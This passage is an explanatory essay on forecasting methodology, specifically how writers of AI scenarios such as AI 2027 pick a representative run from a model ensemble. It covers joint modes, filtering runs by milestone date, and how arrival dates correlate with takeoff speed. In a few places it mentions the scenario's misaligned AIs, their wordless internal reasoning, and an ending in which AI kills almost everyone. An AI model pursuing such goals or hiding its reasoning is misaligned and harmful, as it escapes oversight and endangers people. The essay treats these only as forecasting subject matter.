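At the joint mode, coding automation arrives in about sixteen months, and superintelligence follows less than six months later. Both times are well below the variables' separate modes of 2.1 and 0.74 years. If T and S were independent, the joint mode would be exactly those two values. The correlation lowers it because runs with an early start also tend to have a short takeoff, so they cluster at low values of both variables.

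Only about 5% of the runs in the ensemble reach superintelligence sooner than this "most likely" combination, and the median run takes more than three times as long.

The joint mode is indeed where the runs are most concentrated. In an ensemble of 10,000 runs, about 70 would fall within a window around it that is three months wide in both T and S, compared with about 19 for a window of the same size around the medians, 4 and 2. But those 70 runs are less than 1% of the ensemble, and nearly all the others are slower.

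The problem gets worse with more variables. If a takeoff has ten phases, each with a median of one year and a log standard deviation of 1, and every pair of logarithms has a correlation of 0.5, then each row of Σ adds up to 5.5. At the joint mode, each phase lasts e^(−5.5) years, or about a day and a half, so the whole takeoff lasts about fifteen days. That is implausibly short when each phase has a median of a year. The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs, so the distortion there could be even larger.

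### The units change the answer

The joint mode is so early partly because the calculation measures time in years. On a logarithmic scale, where going from one year to two is as big a step as going from four to eight, the term −(x₁ + x₂) drops out and leaves only the bell curve. The mode then moves to T = 4 and S = 2, which is the median-parameter run, even though the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed.

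The answer also changes if the forecaster works with speed (1/T), the fraction of the distance to coding automation that AI covers per year. The most likely speed is 0.25 × e^(−0.64), or about 0.13 of the distance per year, and at that speed AI reaches coding automation in 7.6 years. The same distribution therefore peaks at 2.1, 4 or 7.6 years, depending on whether the forecaster works in years, doublings or speed.

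Rounding to whole years doesn't solve the problem, because it is only one way to divide time into boxes. If each box is instead twice as wide as the one before, T has a 15% chance of falling between 1 and 2 years, 31% between 2 and 4, 31% between 4 and 8, and 15% between 8 and 16. Two boxes now tie for most likely, one on each side of the median.

The median doesn't have this weakness. Taking logarithms leaves the runs in the same order, and converting to speeds reverses the order, so the same run stays in the middle.

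Comparing likelihoods over equal one-year intervals is reasonable for a story, because stories happen in calendar time and readers care about the year. That is a fair defence of using the modal year for a single milestone. It works less well for a joint mode, which combines dates with quantities like software efficiency, where measuring differences as factors is at least as natural as measuring them as fixed amounts. A writer who finds the most likely values of lognormal inputs on a log scale will set every input to its median, and may not notice that the "most likely run" is the median-parameter run.

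### How AI 2027 got its year

The year in AI 2027's title is the best-known modal date in AI forecasting. In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland explained that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication his median had moved later, but everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

The January 2026 clarification from the AI Futures Project has the history of both men's medians for AGI, which they take to mean TED-AI, the AI that matches top human experts:

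| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, AI 2027 published | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo, the story's lead author, had held a median of 2027 since December 2022, more than a year before there was a draft. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028, a year later than the story's date. The main reason he gave was a forecasting argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing as part of the research meant to accompany the story. Lifland wrote most of the first draft while his own median was eleven years later than the date in it.

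Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, published the finished version of that argument alongside the scenario. Their milestone was the Superhuman Coder, which arrives in 2027 in the story:

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

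These are all-things-considered forecasts. Before those adjustments, every model had 2027 among its most likely years. The medians and modes are consistent because the distributions have a long right tail, so people can agree about the peak and still be years apart on the median. In the case above, a one-in-five chance of "never" moved the median without changing the mode.

Alexander explained the decision to keep 2027 in *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post that presented the scenario. Kokotajlo's median was by then 2028, but 2027 was still his modal prediction, and "it would be annoying to change". Lifland similarly told AXRP that the compute figures were fairly easy to adjust late in the project, but that shifting the events to 2028 or 2029, or making takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have meant a lot of rewriting. Kokotajlo has added that a one-year delay wouldn't have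 changed the story's implications, and that the team would have rewritten it if the modelling had convinced them that 2027 was implausible.

The labour argument is an honest explanation of the choice, but it isn't evidence about when AI will automate coding. The modal argument is fairly weak evidence, because it came after the choice was made and because a modal year can be only a percentage point or two more likely than the years on either side.

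Lifland has offered a better test than either. He considers a modal year acceptable if it lies between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about it being the mode. He says each of the scenario's authors gave at least a 20% chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027, and Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%, so 2027 passes. In the two-variable example, the modal year for coding automation would also pass, since it covers roughly the 19th to the 36th percentiles. The joint mode would fail because it puts superintelligence at about the 5th percentile.

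The authors' openness is harder to judge. A footnote mentioned the longer medians from the start, and Astral Codex Ten told readers on publication to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about one future in five would go at least that fast. That description is more useful than "most likely year" because readers can see from it which way the error will probably go. But the main text of the scenario's introduction didn't include such a statement until November 2025, when Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph saying that 2027 had been their modal year and their medians were somewhat later.

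The choice looks better now than it did then. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario. At that pace, an event that the story places in April 2027, two years after publication, would fall between about June 2027 and February 2028. That is much closer to the modal year than to Lifland's 2030. But this is only one outcome, and any fast outcome would make choosing the mode of a right-skewed distribution look good.

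### Taking the likeliest next event

A writer who has settled on a year still has to decide what happens each month. One appealing rule is to write down whatever is most likely to happen next, then repeat.

Choosing the most likely outcome at each step doesn't always produce the most likely story. Suppose there's a 60% chance that the leading AI company keeps its lead and a 40% chance that a rival catches up. If the company keeps its lead, three outcomes are equally likely to follow. If the rival catches up, there's a 90% chance that governments step in. A writer who follows the rule will choose a story in which the company keeps its lead, and any such story has a probability of 20%. The story in which the rival catches up and governments step in has a probability of 36%.

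A more serious problem is that the story never includes anything surprising. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a "super crazy thing" with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who chooses the more likely outcome for each month will always leave it out.

If an event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the chance that it doesn't happen in three years is 0.97³⁶, or 33%. A writer who picks the more likely outcome each month makes 36 choices that are each 97% likely to be right, but the resulting story is twice as likely to be wrong as right.

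Many kinds of unlikely event are possible, such as a war over Taiwan, a stolen model, a market crash or a sudden breakthrough. If there are ten independent kinds, each with a 3% chance per month, then each has about a 33% chance of not happening in three years, and the chance that none of them happens is about 1 in 58,000.

The single most likely history is the one with no surprises. Any particular history with exactly one surprise is about 32 times less likely, because one event that had a 97% chance of not happening has happened instead, at 3%. But there are 360 such histories, one for each kind of event in each month, so having exactly one surprise is about 11 times as likely as having none. The most likely number of surprises is ten.

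The writer can find the most likely value of a summary statistic, such as the number of surprises in three years, and then choose particular surprises to match it. Each chosen event will be improbable, but the story as a whole will look much more like a typical future than the single most likely run would.

AI 2027 tried to do something like this by feel. Lifland, a co-author, said the team wanted to avoid a story that was too normal, but probably didn't go far enough and perhaps should have included more crazy events. He also said that every improbable event gives critics something to point at. A critic can correctly say that a given twist is very unlikely, and explaining why the story needs some twists anyway takes a paragraph about probability.

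### Does stepping forward make the whole path too early?

One reader took the objection further in an online discussion with Lifland. The reader understood that the authors had found their "mode" by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. If each step takes its most likely time, the reader argued, the path should reach the final event before that event's most likely date. A step that should take six months can't finish more than six months early, but it can easily finish three years late, and adding up the most likely times leaves out those delays. The reader allowed for an exception if the steps were correlated in some very particular way, and expected the true overall mode to look more like the median.

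The two-variable example can test this. Stepping forward, the writer first sets T to its mode, 2.1 years. Given that early start, the most likely takeoff is 0.65 years, a little shorter than the 0.74 that would be likeliest without knowing T. Superintelligence arrives after 2.8 years. The table compares that path with the likeliest date for superintelligence itself, for three different correlations between ln T and ln S:

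| Correlation | Step-by-step path | Modal date for superintelligence | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 years | 4.5 years | 7.0 years |
| 0.6 | 2.8 years | 3.4 years | 6.4 years |
| 1 | 3.0 years | 2.8 years | 6.0 years |

The reader was right that stepping forward puts superintelligence before its own modal date. The gap is about seven months at the example's correlation of 0.6 and 20 months with independent steps. The reader's exception also holds, because the error would disappear and even reverse slightly if both phases always ran fast or slow together.

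The reader was less right about the median, because even the correct modal date, 3.4 years, is three years earlier. If a story had many roughly independent steps, those that finished early would partly offset those that finished late, and the mode of the total time would move toward the median. But when a common cause speeds up or slows down every step, the total stays skewed no matter how many steps there are.

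The published inputs behind AI 2027 make the point more vividly. In one of their two models, Lifland and Jurkovic list the gaps that remain between an AI that has mastered a benchmark of AI research tasks and a Superhuman Coder. They measure each gap in months of progress at the 2024 rate and give it a median and an 80% interval. Six of Lifland's seven gaps are lognormal, so the formula for the peak applies to them directly:

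| Gap | Median (months) | Most likely length (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Handling complex codebases | 3 | 0.4 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 0.5 |
| Managing parallel projects | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Everything else | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | 24.5 | 4 |

A writer who gave each gap its most likely length would get through all six in four months of progress. Using medians would take two years, which is still too short for a typical run because the sum of the medians is less than the median of the total. The step-by-step rule shortens a gap most where Lifland was least sure of its length. The gap for working without outside feedback, which has the widest interval relative to its size, shrinks by the largest factor, from a median of six months to about two weeks.

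Part of that difference comes from using modes at all. Lifland and Jurkovic sample the gaps with a positive correlation, and if the correlation were perfect, the most likely total would also be about four months. A weaker correlation would make that total longer, as in the two-variable example.

Lifland replied that by calling 2027 the mode, he meant only that it was the most likely year for the Superhuman Coder to arrive. That is a belief about the date as a whole, and nobody reached it by adding up steps. The record supports him, because Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 for more than a year before the first draft, so the draft's chain of likeliest next events can't have produced that date.

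His answer doesn't cover everything inside the story. The authors wrote it one period after another, and Lifland described their method as a mixture of choosing what felt most likely at each point and keeping the whole path plausible. The reader's objection applies fully to any interval they set by choosing what felt most likely, and it also applies to the delays they left out. The main chart in *Timelines Forecast* assumes no large-scale pandemic or war, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious supply chain trouble. When Lifland allowed for such things and for modelling mistakes, his median moved from 2028 in the gaps model to 2030. Jurkovic's moved from 2027 to 2028.

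### When the choice isn't a number

Lifland also thinks the mode isn't well defined for most of the decisions in a story. Dates can at least be divided into calendar units, but a choice such as what an AI wants has no natural units, so the most likely option depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

His example was the AI's goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there's a 30% chance the AI's goals match what its developers intended and a 70% chance they don't. If the writer splits the 70% into ten specific wrong goals at 7% each, the most likely single option is an AI with the right goals. If the writer first asks whether the goals are right or wrong, the more likely answer is that they're wrong, so the story is about an AI with wrong goals. If the writer splits the right goals too, into five varieties at 6% each, each wrong goal is again more likely than any right one. The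 plot depends on how the writer divides the options, even though the overall chance of right or wrong goals stays the same.

AI 2027 includes misalignment because its team thought it more likely than not. The team then picked one of the more likely specific forms, in which the AIs come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any goal. Lifland recalled on AXRP that they gave this form about a 10% or 20% chance.

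They treated algorithmic breakthroughs in the same way. If they had asked every month whether each possible invention would appear, the answer would nearly always have been no, and the AI in the story might have reached superhuman coding with no new ideas. They instead assumed that some breakthroughs would probably come before superhuman coding, and chose the ones that seemed most likely. One let a model pass its internal numerical state back to itself, so that it could reason without writing its thoughts in words. Lifland thought that any individual breakthrough might have less than an even chance of arriving so soon, and a far smaller chance of arriving in any particular month.

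Going from broad questions to narrow ones is sensible, because the broad questions matter most to readers and are the ones on which a forecaster is most likely to have a considered view. But this doesn't make the result objective. Someone with the same beliefs could follow the same rule, ask whether governments would intervene in time before asking about the AI's goals, and write a different story.

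## Choosing a run by fixing a milestone date

A writer can avoid arguing about the most likely year by assuming a date for the milestone. The story then describes what would probably happen next if, for example, AI automated coding in 2027. A reader who expects that to happen in 2035 can still learn something from the story.

Fixing the date also changes what else is likely in the run. In the main takeoff models, runs that start early also tend to have a fast takeoff, so a writer who changes the year but leaves everything else at its usual value may end up with a story that hardly any run resembles.

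### Filtering the ensemble

The procedure is short:

1. Choose a milestone and a window of dates, and discard every run that misses the window.
2. Report what share of the runs is left.
3. Choose a typical run from the survivors.

The result is a conditional run. In the two-variable example, suppose the writer wants coding automation in the third year, so its arrival time, T, must lie between 2 and 3. About 17% of the runs meet this condition. Their median takeoff duration, S, is 1.4 years, and 34% have a takeoff shorter than one year, compared with 24% in the whole ensemble. A typical run in this group has T = 2.5 and S = 1.4, which puts superintelligence at year 3.9.

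Requiring coding automation *by* the end of the third year keeps 36% of the runs, because it also includes runs where automation happens very early. Those runs have especially short takeoffs, so the median takeoff falls to 1.1 years. "By 2027" and "in 2027" are therefore different assumptions and need different stories.

A narrow window gives a cleaner answer but leaves fewer runs. Only 4% of the runs have coding automation in the first year, so an ensemble of 1,000 would contain about 40 of them, and any statement about the fastest tenth of those would depend on four runs. Simulating more runs fixes the shortage, but runs that meet a rare condition still come from the tails of the input distributions, where forecasters usually have the least evidence.

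Extra conditions quickly reduce the number of runs left to choose from. If the writer also requires a takeoff shorter than a year, only about 6% of the original ensemble remains.

The share of runs that match the chosen milestone date shows how much of the forecast the story represents. That share should be reported with the date of the forecast, because forecasts change. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, recorded before AI 2040 came out, Lifland put his 20th percentile for the Automated Coder at roughly the end of 2027. A story that assumed coding automation by then would have represented about a fifth of his distribution. By November 2026, less than a year later, he and his colleagues thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. By the model's definition, that AI must also be able to automate coding, so they now considered coding automation by the end of 2027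 probable.

The passage of time also rules out runs. If two years pass in the example and nobody has automated coding, the runs with T below 2 are no longer possible. The remaining 81% have a median takeoff of about 2.4 years. A forecaster who revises the arrival date because the milestone hasn't happened yet therefore needs to revise the takeoff forecast too.

### Moving one run along the calendar

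A tempting shortcut is to take a finished run and move every event earlier by the same amount. The median-parameter run, for example, has coding automation in year 4 and superintelligence in year 6. If the writer moves coding automation to year 2.1, superintelligence moves to year 4.1, and the takeoff still lasts two years.

In the example, this is a problem because the date carries information about takeoff speed. Among runs with T close to 2.1, the median takeoff is 1.2 years, and only about 27% last two years or more. The mismatch grows as the writer moves the run further. One run in the first section's table has T = 13.3 and S = 7.3. If the writer moves it earlier so that coding automation happens at year 2.5, its takeoff is longer than about 98% of the takeoffs that actually start then.

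A writer could also shorten every interval in the run by the same factor. Kokotajlo does something similar when he measures real progress against AI 2027. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update calculates that if progress continued at 75% of the story's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and he adds that 60% would mean early 2028. He uses this method only to estimate the arrival date. Applying it to the whole story would mean assuming that the length of the takeoff changes in proportion to the wait before it.

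For the two-variable example, the three approaches give:

| Method | Coding automation | Takeoff duration | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide the median-parameter run | year 2.1 | 2.0 years | year 4.1 |
| Squeeze the median-parameter run | year 2.1 | 1.1 years | year 3.2 |
| Filter, then take the median takeoff | year 2.1 | 1.2 years | year 3.3 |

The median takeoff for a given T is 2 × (T/4)^0.75. The exponent is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two log standard deviations, 0.6 × 1.0/0.8. Sliding a run is equivalent to using an exponent of 0, and squeezing it to using 1. Squeezing comes close here because 0.75 is close to 1, but with a weak correlation, squeezing would do worse than sliding.

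Neither shortcut deals with compute. Suppose the leading company's compute triples every year. A run moved three years earlier then has 27 times as much compute as the company could own at the new date. If the writer corrects the number, effective compute no longer crosses the threshold at which AI reached the milestone. To keep the milestone at the new date, the writer has to assume either that the threshold was lower or that the software was much better, and either assumption changes what should happen next.

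Davidson estimated in 2023 that the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and that by 2030 the remaining room would be only a factor of 10 to 100. An early takeoff can therefore get a big burst of progress by putting existing chips to work on one project, while progress in a later one has to wait for factories to make more chips. If the writer moves a 2030 takeoff back to 2024, the story will lack that burst.

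Lining runs up by a milestone does make sense for some purposes. Davidson asks what the world looks like a given number of years before AI can readily automate every cognitive task. This puts all his runs on a common countdown:

| Median doubling time | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 2.9 years | 2.4 years | 1.2 years | 0.2 years |
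| Computing power per dollar | 3.1 years | 2.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.3 years |
| World output | 21.1 years | 8.4 years | 2.4 years | 0.7 years |

The countdown shows a writer how abruptly things change near the end, whatever year that is. Davidson thinks the figures for world output are too fast, because his model ignores the time it takes to deploy AI. He also took each median separately, and he warns that the median run for hardware is generally not the median run for software. The countdown may therefore not match any single run, so the writer still has to find an actual one.

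### Why an early start usually means a fast takeoff

Lifland gave the basic reason on AXRP. Much of his uncertainty about both periods comes from not knowing how much capability AI companies get for a given amount of input. If AI automates coding within a year, getting there evidently didn't take very much training compute or algorithmic progress, and getting from there to superintelligence probably won't either.

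Suppose coding automation is 20 points of capability away, and superintelligence 20 points beyond that. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points in an easy world and 5 in a hard one. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the easy world takes two years to automate coding and two more to reach superintelligence, while the hard world takes four years for each step. Someone who sees coding automation arrive after two years knows they are in the easy world and can predict a two-year takeoff.

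In this argument, the early date and the fast takeoff have the same cause, which is that AI progress is easier than people had thought. The early date is evidence of that cause, and how strong the evidence is depends on why the milestone came early. If a government doubled the leading company's supply of chips, coding automation might arrive sooner even if AI progress were no easier than people had thought, so the early date would be weaker evidence. A filtered set of runs includes all the reasons for an early arrival that the model contains, in proportions that depend on the inputs, but it excludes reasons the model leaves out, such as a government programme.

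The AI Futures Model has the link for two reasons, according to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post. Some inputs affect how much automation helps both before and after the Superhuman Coder. For example, a company that is short of compute for experiments gets less out of AI programmers in either period. The modellers also specified correlations between the inputs that control how quickly coding improves and those that control how quickly research taste improves.

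These reasons deserve different amounts of trust. The shared inputs follow from the model's structure, so anyone who accepts the equations has to accept some link. The modellers chose the specified correlations by judgment, and a sceptic could set them to zero.

The August update gives the judgment some support. In it, Halstead, one of the modellers, discusses early results from P-Zero Research indicating that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. He took this as a reason to expect the Automated Coder sooner, because if human-level taste is nearer than he had thought, human-level coding probably is too. The modellers had built the same connection into the inputs, but one forecaster's reasoning is hardly an independent test of it.

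### How strong the link is

The modellers measured the effect using b, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, which was about 0.7 in AI 2027's takeoff model. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, with Lifland's inputs:

| | Share of runs with b below about 0.7 |
|---|---|
| All runs | 17% |
| Runs that reach the Superhuman Coder in 2027 | 35% |

Filtering by date doubles the share of runs whose doublings shorten at least as sharply as in AI 2027's median case. Equivalently, runs with b below 0.7 were about 2.6 times as likely as the other runs to reach the Superhuman Coder in 2027.

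This is good evidence that a story set in 2027 should have a faster takeoff than one set at the median date, but it is weaker evidence for the particular takeoff in AI 2027. The scenario used that year because its writers thought it was among the most likely, and in their later model, about two thirds of the runs that reach the milestone in 2027 have a less aggressive feedback loop than the scenario did.

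That doesn't mean two thirds of those runs have slower takeoffs, because growing compute makes the newer model faster at the same b. The 0.7 boundary is also approximate. The old model's inputs implied values between 0.64 and 0.78 at different points in the takeoff, and moving the boundary would change both percentages.

The figures also apply only to one milestone and one version of the model. The 35% is for the Superhuman Coder, which is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, so it doesn't apply to a story about an Automated Coder in 2027. The August 2026 revisions have opposing effects, because waiting for training runs slows the fastest takeoffs while Lifland's higher estimates for research taste lower b. The direction of the effect is more likely to still hold after these changes than the exact percentages.

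The forecasts published with AI 2027 couldn't have produced such a comparison, because one model predicted the arrival of the Superhuman Coder and a separate one predicted the takeoff. Lifland illustrated the takeoff calculation on AXRP with rough numbers. If human researchers would need three years to reach the next milestone, and the Superhuman Coder makes research five times as fast, the step takes three fifths of a year. The calculation doesn't include the Superhuman Coder's arrival date, so a writer could start the takeoff in 2027 or 2040 and get the same result, unless someone re-estimated the inputs.

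Filtering needs a single model that simulates both periods in every run.

### Reweighting the runs

The link between date and speed also affects forecasters who don't discard any runs. In the August update, Halstead thought the model was too confident about an early Automated Coder. He lowered the probability of arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, then reweighted the runs to match.

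A simplified example with three groups shows the effect of this reweighting. Runs that automate coding before 2030 fall from 70% of the total to 60%, so each counts as about 0.86 of a run. Runs that do so between 2030 and 2035 make up about 20% both before and after, so their weight stays the same. Runs that do so after 2035 rise from about 10% to 20%, so each counts double.

If runs with late arrival dates tend to have slow takeoffs, this reweighting also makes the takeoff forecast slower, even though Halstead was only correcting the arrival date. That is appropriate if the link is real, but if it is an artefact of the inputs, the reweighting carries the error from one forecast into the other.

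Filtering is the extreme case of weighting, where runs inside the date window get a weight of one and runs outside it get zero. Less extreme weights are better when the writer believes a date is likely but not certain. The writer can draw a run at random using these weights, and the date and the takeoff will still come from the same simulated history.

### Whether the link has the right sign

Kokotajlo isn't sure that early takeoffs are the fast ones. In the AI Futures Project's December post, he said part of him expects the opposite. If coding automation comes late, vast amounts of compute will have piled up by then. The first methods to automate coding may also use compute very inefficiently, leaving plenty of room for quick improvements once AI starts working on them.

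Training an AI takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a human-level AI can immediately run a great many copies. Astral Codex Ten's account of the Full Takeoff Model quotes a rough example from Davidson. If training takes 10^32 operations over four months and each copy needs 10^16 operations a second, a tenth of the company's training capacity can run about 100 million copies to do software research.

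The number of copies rises with the size of the training run. If human-level AI needed only 10^28 operations, the same calculation would give about 10,000 copies, fewer than the 20,000 good human researchers the example assumes are already working on AI software. Davidson warns that with training requirements below 10^28, there may not be enough AIs to speed up research much. With requirements that low, human-level AI would arrive very early, but the step from there to superintelligence could be slower than usual.

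Lifland's argument is about how hard the whole path is, and Kokotajlo's is about what resources are available when takeoff begins. Both can be right, and whether a later takeoff is faster or slower depends on which effect is larger. There are three reasons to think Lifland's usually is. A late arrival suggests that each improvement takes more work, so some of the extra compute would be needed just to maintain the same rate of progress. Lifland also expects growth in compute and research staff to slow a lot in the 2030s, so a late takeoff would begin with more chips but add to them more slowly. Finally, the AI Futures Model already includes growing compute, and takeoff was still faster in the runs that reached the milestone early.

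That last point won't persuade someone who doubts the model, and Kokotajlo does to some extent. He trusted it less on takeoff speeds than on arrival dates. He also didn't expect much evidence to settle the matter within a year, because he thought people mainly disagreed about how to model takeoff at all.

A writer can at least check how much depends on the answer. In the two-variable example, setting T to 2.1 means that z₁, the random number behind T, is ln(2.1/4)/0.8, or about −0.81. The formula for the takeoff duration becomes

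S = 2 × e^(0.6 × (−0.81)) × e^(0.8 z₂) ≈ 1.2 × e^(0.8 z₂)

The other random number, z₂, is as likely to be positive as negative, so the median takeoff is 1.2 years. S is below one year when z₂ is below about −0.26, which happens 40% of the time. If the correlation is zero, z₁ drops out of the formula and z₂ has a coefficient of 1. If it is −0.6, the sign in front of 0.6 flips:

| Correlation between ln T and ln S | Median takeoff when T = 2.1 | Chance of takeoff within a year |
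|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 years | 40% |
| 0 | 2.0 years | 24% |
| −0.6 | 3.2 years | 7% |

T and S each have the same distribution in every row, so giving separate percentiles for them wouldn't tell readers which row applied. For a story that begins with early coding automation, the rows range from superintelligence arriving within about a year to a takeoff long enough to include an American presidential election.

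### When a faster takeoff arrives later

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a faster takeoff can go with either earlier or later full automation, depending on which inputs vary. The important input is the effective FLOP gap between AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform them all. A narrower gap makes takeoff faster because less additional effective compute is needed to cross it. But if the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a narrower gap also makes full automation arrive later.

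Partly automating research speeds up all later progress. When the gap is wide, AI can do 20% of the tasks long before it can do all of them, so it has years to help with research and attract investment. When the gap is narrow, AI is of little use until shortly before it can do all the tasks, so people have to make most of the progress with little help from it.

In an invented example, full automation requires 12 more tenfold increases in effective compute. Progress runs at one tenfold increase every two years until AI can do 20% of tasks, and at one every year after that.

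| | Total distance | Gap | Years until 20% | Takeoff | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 | 4 | 16 | 4 years | year 20 |
| Narrower gap | 12 | 2 | 20 | 2 years | year 22 |
| Easier AI overall | 9 | 3 | 12 | 3 years | year 15 |

Narrowing the gap halves the length of the takeoff and delays its end by two years. Making AI easier overall also shortens the takeoff, but moves its end five years earlier.

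In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report called the first of these effects counter-intuitive and complained that it kept coming up. The labels add to the confusion. Davidson gives each input a "conservative" and an "aggressive" value, where aggressive means faster takeoff, so an aggressive value for the gap can produce a later date. Someone who sets every input to "aggressive" to get an early, explosive story may therefore be delaying the date with one of those settings.

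Across the whole ensemble, the difficulty of AI varies too, and it pulls the other way. If full automation is only a few tenfold increases away, the gap can't be wider than that. Companies will also have used less of the world's chips by the time takeoff begins, so they have more room for a sudden expansion. Davidson reran his simulation with a much lower estimate of the compute that human-level AI needs, and both the date and the takeoff changed:

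| | Median requirement of about 10^36 operations | Median requirement of about 10^31 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of full automation | 2043 | 2033 |
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

So easier AI comes earlier and takes off faster, as in the AI Futures Model. This is again partly due to correlations the modeller specified. Davidson correlated low training requirements with narrow gaps and faster growth in investment, and he suspects he set his correlations too high, which would exaggerate the extreme outcomes.

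The reviewer asked for two additions that would help a writer here. One was the effect of changing a single input, averaged over the possible values of all the others, which shows what happens if the gap is narrower and nothing else changes. The other was the correlation, across every run, between each input and the results. This is closer to what filtering measures, because selecting runs with an early date also selects the conditions that usually accompany it. The two measures can have opposite signs in Davidson's model, so moving a slider on the website until the date looks right can't replace filtering.

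The overall pattern may also not hold for every date. Davidson thinks that avoiding human-level AI until after 2060 probably requires both very high training requirements and a narrow gap. Filtering for very late dates would therefore tend to select runs with narrow gaps, some of which could have late but quick takeoffs. A single correlation can't capture this, so the writer has to look at the runs in the chosen window.

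### Fixing the date of superintelligence

So far the fixed milestone has come at the start of takeoff. If the writer fixes the end of takeoff instead, the selected runs with a longer period before takeoff will have a shorter takeoff, even if the two lengths are unrelated in the full ensemble.

Suppose coding automation takes either 2 or 4 years, with equal chances, and takeoff independently lasts either 1 or 3 years. There are four equally likely runs:

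| Coding automation | Takeoff | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| year 2 | 1 year | year 3 |
| year 2 | 3 years | year 5 |
| year 4 | 1 year | year 5 |
| year 4 | 3 years | year 7 |

If the writer keeps only the runs that reach superintelligence in year 5, two remain, one with an early start and a slow takeoff and one with a late start and a fast takeoff. The start date was unrelated to takeoff speed in the full ensemble, but in these two runs the writer can infer takeoff speed from the start date. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox.

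The same thing happens in the two-variable example with the correlation set to zero. Among runs that reach superintelligence at year 5, the middle 80% reach coding automation between about year 1.6 and year 4.5. Their takeoffs last from 3.4 years down to about half a year, and each month's delay in coding automation shortens the takeoff by exactly one month. The positive correlation of 0.6 can't prevent this, since the time to coding automation and the takeoff must still add up to 5 years.

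Among stories with the same end date, those with earlier coding automation have longer takeoffs only because the end date is fixed. A reader comparing several of them could mistakenly conclude that early starts cause slow takeoffs.

The end date alone leaves the most important part of the plot open. A writer who fixes superintelligence at year 5 can choose between three years of public upheaval and six months of panic, since both fit that date. Fixing the start of takeoff is usually better for a story about how people respond to AI, because the writer can then use the model to estimate how long they have. If the end date is the point of the story, the writer should report the range of takeoff lengths among the runs that meet the condition and explain why the story uses one of them.

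Filtering runs by date doesn't work when the date comes from policy. In AI 2040, governments hold superintelligence back until 2040. Filtering for runs that reach superintelligence in 2040 would select worlds where AI is hard to build, but AI 2040 is about a world where people could build it sooner and decide to wait. The ensemble doesn't include that run, so the writer has to change the events within an existing one.

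### What a conditional story can claim

A writer who fixes a milestone date can claim that if the milestone comes by then, the takeoff will probably go a certain way. What the writer can call probable depends on the runs that match the date. In the two-variable example, 67% of the runs in which coding automation comes in the third year have a takeoff shorter than two years, so a writer can fairly say that takeoff would probably take less than two years. Only 34% have a takeoff shorter than a year, so a story with an eight-month takeoff needs a weaker word, such as "could".

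The claim doesn't hold in reverse. About a third of the runs with coding automation in the third year have takeoffs under a year, but only about 23% of the runs with takeoffs that short have coding automation in the third year. Being convinced that takeoff will be fast therefore isn't enough to conclude that it will start in year three.

Fixing the date also doesn't make that date more likely. The chance of coding automation in the third year is 17%, and the chance of a takeoff under two years if that happens is 67%, so the chance of both is about 11%. Readers who remember the story but forget the "if" will think the chance of both is 67%, about six times what the writer forecast.

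The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI development down, so a story filtered from them depends on that assumption as well as on the chosen milestone date. In the December 2025 figures, a Superhuman Coder arriving as early as 2027 made a sharply accelerating takeoff about twice as likely, but at 35% it was still less likely than not.

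## Writing the run by hand

A writer can also make up the run, deciding what happens in each period by using a model's numbers where they are available and judgment for everything else. The result may look like some of the simulated runs, but it wasn't produced by sampling the model's inputs and may not satisfy its equations.

AI 2027 is a run of this kind. Its authors worked on the story and the quantitative forecasts side by side for months, and they finished the forecasts of dates and speed too late to change the story much. Because the story came with long forecasts, some readers mistakenly assumed that the authors had run a model and written up the result.

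### How the authors drafted AI 2027

Lifland wrote the first version in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain on the scenario's website that they wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They weren't aiming for a particular ending. In the first ending they reached, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone. They later added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

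Writing the events in chronological order keeps causes ahead of effects, which a curve assembled from medians can't guarantee. Once the writers know where the first draft leads, they can start over and fix early chapters that made later ones implausible.

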